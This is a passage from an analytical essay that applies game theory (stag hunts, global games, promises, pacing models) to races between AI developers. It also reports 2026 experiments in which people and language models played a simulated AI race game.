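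In such models only the upward chain can start. A threshold above one half still rules out restraint. A threshold below one half makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a joint race remains an equilibrium at every value of q*. For the downward chain to start, each side must think it possible that racing would hurt it even when its rival races. That happens if a second racer adds enough danger, as in Conitzer's first case, where two self-improvement processes cause twice as much expected damage as one. Evidence that each additional racer adds to the danger would therefore help start the downward chain, which evidence of a larger prize could not do.

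The effect of doubt also depends on its form. The hunters in van Damme and Carlsson's version all estimate the same thing, the number of hares in the forest. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that Rousseau instead described a hunter who deserts his post because a hare happens to run past him, and one hunter's luck is independent of another's. If each side has a small, independent chance of a temptation that makes it race, a side with ordinary payoffs has no reason to think its rival is tempted, so the doubt doesn't spread. In the base example, joint restraint remains an equilibrium as long as each side's chance of being tempted is below one third. Such uncertainty can support any of a game's equilibria, so it gives no reason to prefer the risk-dominant one. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the kind of doubt to assume depends on the context.

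AI rivals probably face both kinds of uncertainty. Two developers that privately test their systems for dangerous behavior are estimating much the same danger, each with some error, and doubt spreads under those conditions. A change of president or a chief executive's private ambition is more like the hare that passes one hunter in a stag hunt, a temptation for one side only.

If the two sides shared a single published test result and had no private information, each would know exactly what the other had seen, and the chain could not start. Morris and Shin use a similar idea to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Each trader who hears a public statement knows that the other traders heard it too. A joint assessment of AI risk could have the same outsized effect, though a reassuring one would encourage racing.

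The result is also most reliable for two players with two choices each. In *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend it to any number of players and actions and find that the outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors. This general case is closer to AI development, where more than two developers each choose among many speeds.

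Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which people often failed to reach the better equilibrium, and *When less information is good enough* (Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown, 2025) describes the evidence on stag hunts with known payoffs as mixed.

### More than two racers

Suppose n developers are racing, and restraint is worthwhile only if all of them restrain, because any one racer can take the prize or cause the disaster. Each developer now does better by restraining only if the probability that all the others restrain is above the threshold q*. Van Damme and Carlsson show that the global-game argument then predicts restraint only if q* is below 1/n.

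If a developer's estimate of the danger lies exactly on the dividing line, all the others restrain only if their estimates are higher, which means that this developer's error is the lowest of the n. Each of the n errors is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that all the others restrain is 1/n.

q* is below 1/n when the loss R − T is more than n − 1 times the loss P − S. In the base example, this requires R to exceed 4 + 4n. The table gives this bound on R and the limits on q* from two other selection rules that van Damme and Carlsson compare.

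| Racers | Limit on q* in the global game | R needed for that limit | Limit under Harsanyi and Selten's procedure | Limit if each rival separately gets even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In the hopeful version of the base example, abundance raises R from 10 to 20 and changes nothing else, and the threshold is 0.25. Restraint is then the safer choice with two or three racers. The two choices tie with four, and racing is safer with six, the number of companies that signed the White House Accord.

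The rules give different thresholds because they rest on different assumptions about how closely the rivals' choices are linked. In the global game, the others tend to restrain together because they are all estimating the same danger. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure starts from the assumption that each rival restrains independently with probability 1 − q*. The last column is based on each rival restraining independently with probability one half. All the rules give a threshold of one half for two sides, so one half is fairly robust for a contest between two countries but a poor guide to a contest among six companies.

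The requirement on q* is looser if an agreement can survive a holdout. For a developer on the dividing line between restraint and racing, every number of other restrainers from zero to n − 1 is equally likely. With six developers, the chance that at least four of the other five restrain is 2/6. If restraint is still worthwhile with one racer outside the agreement, q* has to be below 0.33 instead of 0.17, and if it is still worthwhile with two, q* has to be below 0.50. An agreement might survive a holdout that has too little computing power to catch up, or one that the others can quickly overtake.

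*Group size as selection device* lists experiments on bank runs, stag hunts and similar games in which group size affected which equilibrium people reached. So the number of racers probably matters in practice, even if the exact rule is uncertain.

### A leader and a laggard

When two rivals have different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of products only needs their two thresholds to add up to less than one for restraint to be risk dominant, so one threshold can be well above one half. The global game explains why the sum matters. Suppose the leader restrains at a lower estimate of the danger than the laggard does. A leader whose estimate is exactly at its own cutoff expects the laggard's estimate to be below the laggard's higher cutoff, so it thinks the laggard will probably race. A laggard at its cutoff thinks the leader will probably restrain. The probability that each gives,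 at its cutoff, to the other restraining depends on the same gap between the cutoffs, so the two probabilities always add up to one.

Suppose the leader would lose 6 by breaking mutual restraint but only 2 by restraining alone, because its lead gives it room to slow down. The laggard would lose only 1 by breaking mutual restraint, since a joint safe pace keeps it in second place, but 5 by restraining alone. The leader's threshold is 2/8 = 0.25 and the laggard's is 5/6 = 0.83. Racing is risk dominant, because the product of the losses is 2 × 5 = 10 for racing and 6 × 1 = 6 for restraint. The leader needs to be only 25 percent sure that the laggard will restrain, but it has good reason to be less sure than that, because the laggard would need to be 83 percent sure of the leader.

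Whether an additional gain from joint restraint makes restraint risk dominant can depend on who gets it. Giving 1 more to the leader raises the product for restraint from 6 to 7, which isn't enough. Giving it to the laggard instead doubles the product to 12 and makes restraint risk dominant. A leader that wants restraint should therefore direct the benefits of joint development toward the side with less to lose by breaking restraint. If the two sides instead share abundance in proportion to their positions, most of it goes to the leader, where it has less effect.

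### What a promise proves

Talking may not be enough to bring two sides to the better equilibrium, because a player who intends to break an agreement may also want the other player to believe in it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued against relying on such agreements in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Some other game theorists, as van Damme and Carlsson report, argue that players who know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium can reach it even without talking.

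In the base example, a side that plans to race gets 8 if its rival restrains and 4 if its rival races, so it gains 4 by persuading the rival to restrain. A side that plans to restrain also wants the rival to restrain, since it then gets 10 instead of 0. Both would promise to restrain, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

The gain from a false promise is T − P, and it grows with the prize the winner captures. In the model in which the winner takes a share θ of the abundance, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and θ = 0.6, the gain is 38 − 30 = 8 when the total is 100 and 80 when the total is 1,000. If the additional 900 is split equally whoever wins, the gain stays at 8. Aumann's argument requires only T > P, so the size of the gain matters only if lying carries a penalty. A loss of reputation worth 20 would deter the false promise when the total is 100, but not when it is 1,000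 and the winner takes 60 percent of everything.

A promise can still move a belief across a threshold if racers don't always lie. Suppose a side gives its rival even odds of restraining, every rival planning to restrain promises to do so, and a rival planning to race makes the same promise with probability m. After hearing the promise, the side should put the chance of restraint at 1 / (1 + m). If racers always lie, that is still 0.5. If half of them lie, it is 0.67, just enough to meet the threshold in the base example. A threshold of 0.80 would require that at most a quarter lie. Abundance that a winner can capture therefore hurts the prospects for restraint both by raising the threshold in most of the models and by making lying more common.

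Aumann's objection to promises has a good reply. In a stag hunt, a side that expects its rival to believe its promise does best by keeping it, because R exceeds T. The promise coordinates the two sides' expectations even if it reveals nothing about their characters. The reply fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where a side does best by breaking a promise its rival believes. Even in a stag hunt, each side must still judge whether the other believed its promise, and this kind of doubt spreads in a global game.

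Removing the motive to lie isn't enough to make talk work either. In van Damme and Carlsson's $10,000 bet with a stranger, someone who plans to decline has no reason to deceive you, because they get nothing whatever you do, but people still hesitate when the threshold is 0.9. Talk helps most when the threshold is already low, or when the two sides exchange evidence that is hard to fake, such as access to each other's test results.

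### Choosing a speed and watching the rival

These arguments all assume that each side decides only once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model either firm can respond immediately if the other breaks away. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a yearly chance, λ, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Three other numbers determine the outcome. A firm's own advance at full speed makes its profit grow at a rate α, its rival's advance at full speed reduces that growth by β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. If λ is the same at any distance ahead of the safety threshold, the boundaries between the three regions follow from a simple comparison of growth and risk:

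- When both firms race, their profits grow by α − β a year. When both keep to the safe pace, they grow by g(α − β). If λ is below the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer the joint race, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium.
- A leader that slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α in growth and avoids λ until the rival catches up. If λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even against a racer, so universal racing is not an equilibrium.
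- Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

For example, if α is 10 percent, β is 4 percent and safety research moves at half of full speed, the boundaries are 3 and 5 percent a year. The firms' expectations of each other matter only between these boundaries. In that range, a firm can't bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its committed rival catches up ends with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

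The overall size of profits has no effect here, as in Gan's model, but their growth rate matters. If AI becomes more lucrative, so that α rises to 13 percent while β stays at 4, joint growth rises from 6 to 9 percent and the boundaries move up to 4.5 and 6.5 percent. A disaster risk of 4 percent a year allowed joint pacing before but no longer does.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also give a belief threshold, q*. Suppose each firm either races regardless or keeps to the safe pace until it sees its rival racing and then races too. If firms see each other's progress immediately, a firm loses nothing by trying the cautious strategy, and q* is zero throughout the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before firms see each other's progress, because companies often keep their most advanced models internal for some time before release. The table gives q* for two delays, with λ at 4 percent,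 β at 4 percent and future profits discounted at 10 percent a year.

| Joint profit growth at full speed | Value of joint pacing, in years of current profit | q* with a six-month delay | q* with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14.3 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 7.5% | 16.0 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 9% | 18.2 | none | none |

Joint pacing becomes more valuable with each row, but it also requires more trust. In the last row both firms would rather race together, partly because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

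Faster safety research or a shorter delay could offset the effect of faster growth. If some of the new wealth speeds up safety research, so that g rises from one half to three quarters, the lower boundary at 9 percent growth falls from 4.5 to 2.25 percent, and pacing is possible again. Shortening the delay helps at moderate growth rates, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on models before release. No amount of openness helps in the last row, because neither firm would want to pace.

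### People and language models in the same race

Two experiments from 2026 tested how people play a small AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, 340 people played an online game in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

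The game allows a direct test of the belief threshold, although the paper doesn't calculate one. The test assumes that players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, which is the average length.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | q* | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | none | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 0.68 | 55.8% |
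| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.03 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, racing is risk dominant. At 90 percent, restraint is risk dominant by a wide margin, since playing safe is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is at least 3 percent likely to do the same. People chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. The 10 percent group, which they added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often.

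The rival's previous choice was a much better guide. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high, after adjusting for other factors. Players tended to follow a rival who had raced even when racing was a bad bet. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result depended on the statistical model. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices. The researchers did not plan the analyses of rivals and position in advance, and a setback in this game hurts only the player who suffers it, unlike a catastrophe that both sides share. Even so, the results are evidence against expecting restraint merely because a threshold is low.

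*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the same game, with the same prize and the same three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 followed the payoffs most closely, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. People's choices varied far more than any single model's.

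Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model shows the steady increase that the 1/n rule would suggest, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is a weak test of the rule.

Language models may also not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues quizzed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how the race would change after a move only 22 percent of the time. When they told models to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one, each model's share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Developers who ask AI systems for advice on a race might therefore get answers that depend more on the wording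 of the request than on the payoffs.

Both experiments varied the risk and held the prize at 100, so neither tested whether abundance encourages restraint. The payoffs suggest that such a test should vary the loser's share of the prize, not only its size. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 would lower q* only from 0.68 to 0.67, because the loser still gets none of it. Keeping the prize at 100 and giving the loser 20 of it would lower q* to 0.09.
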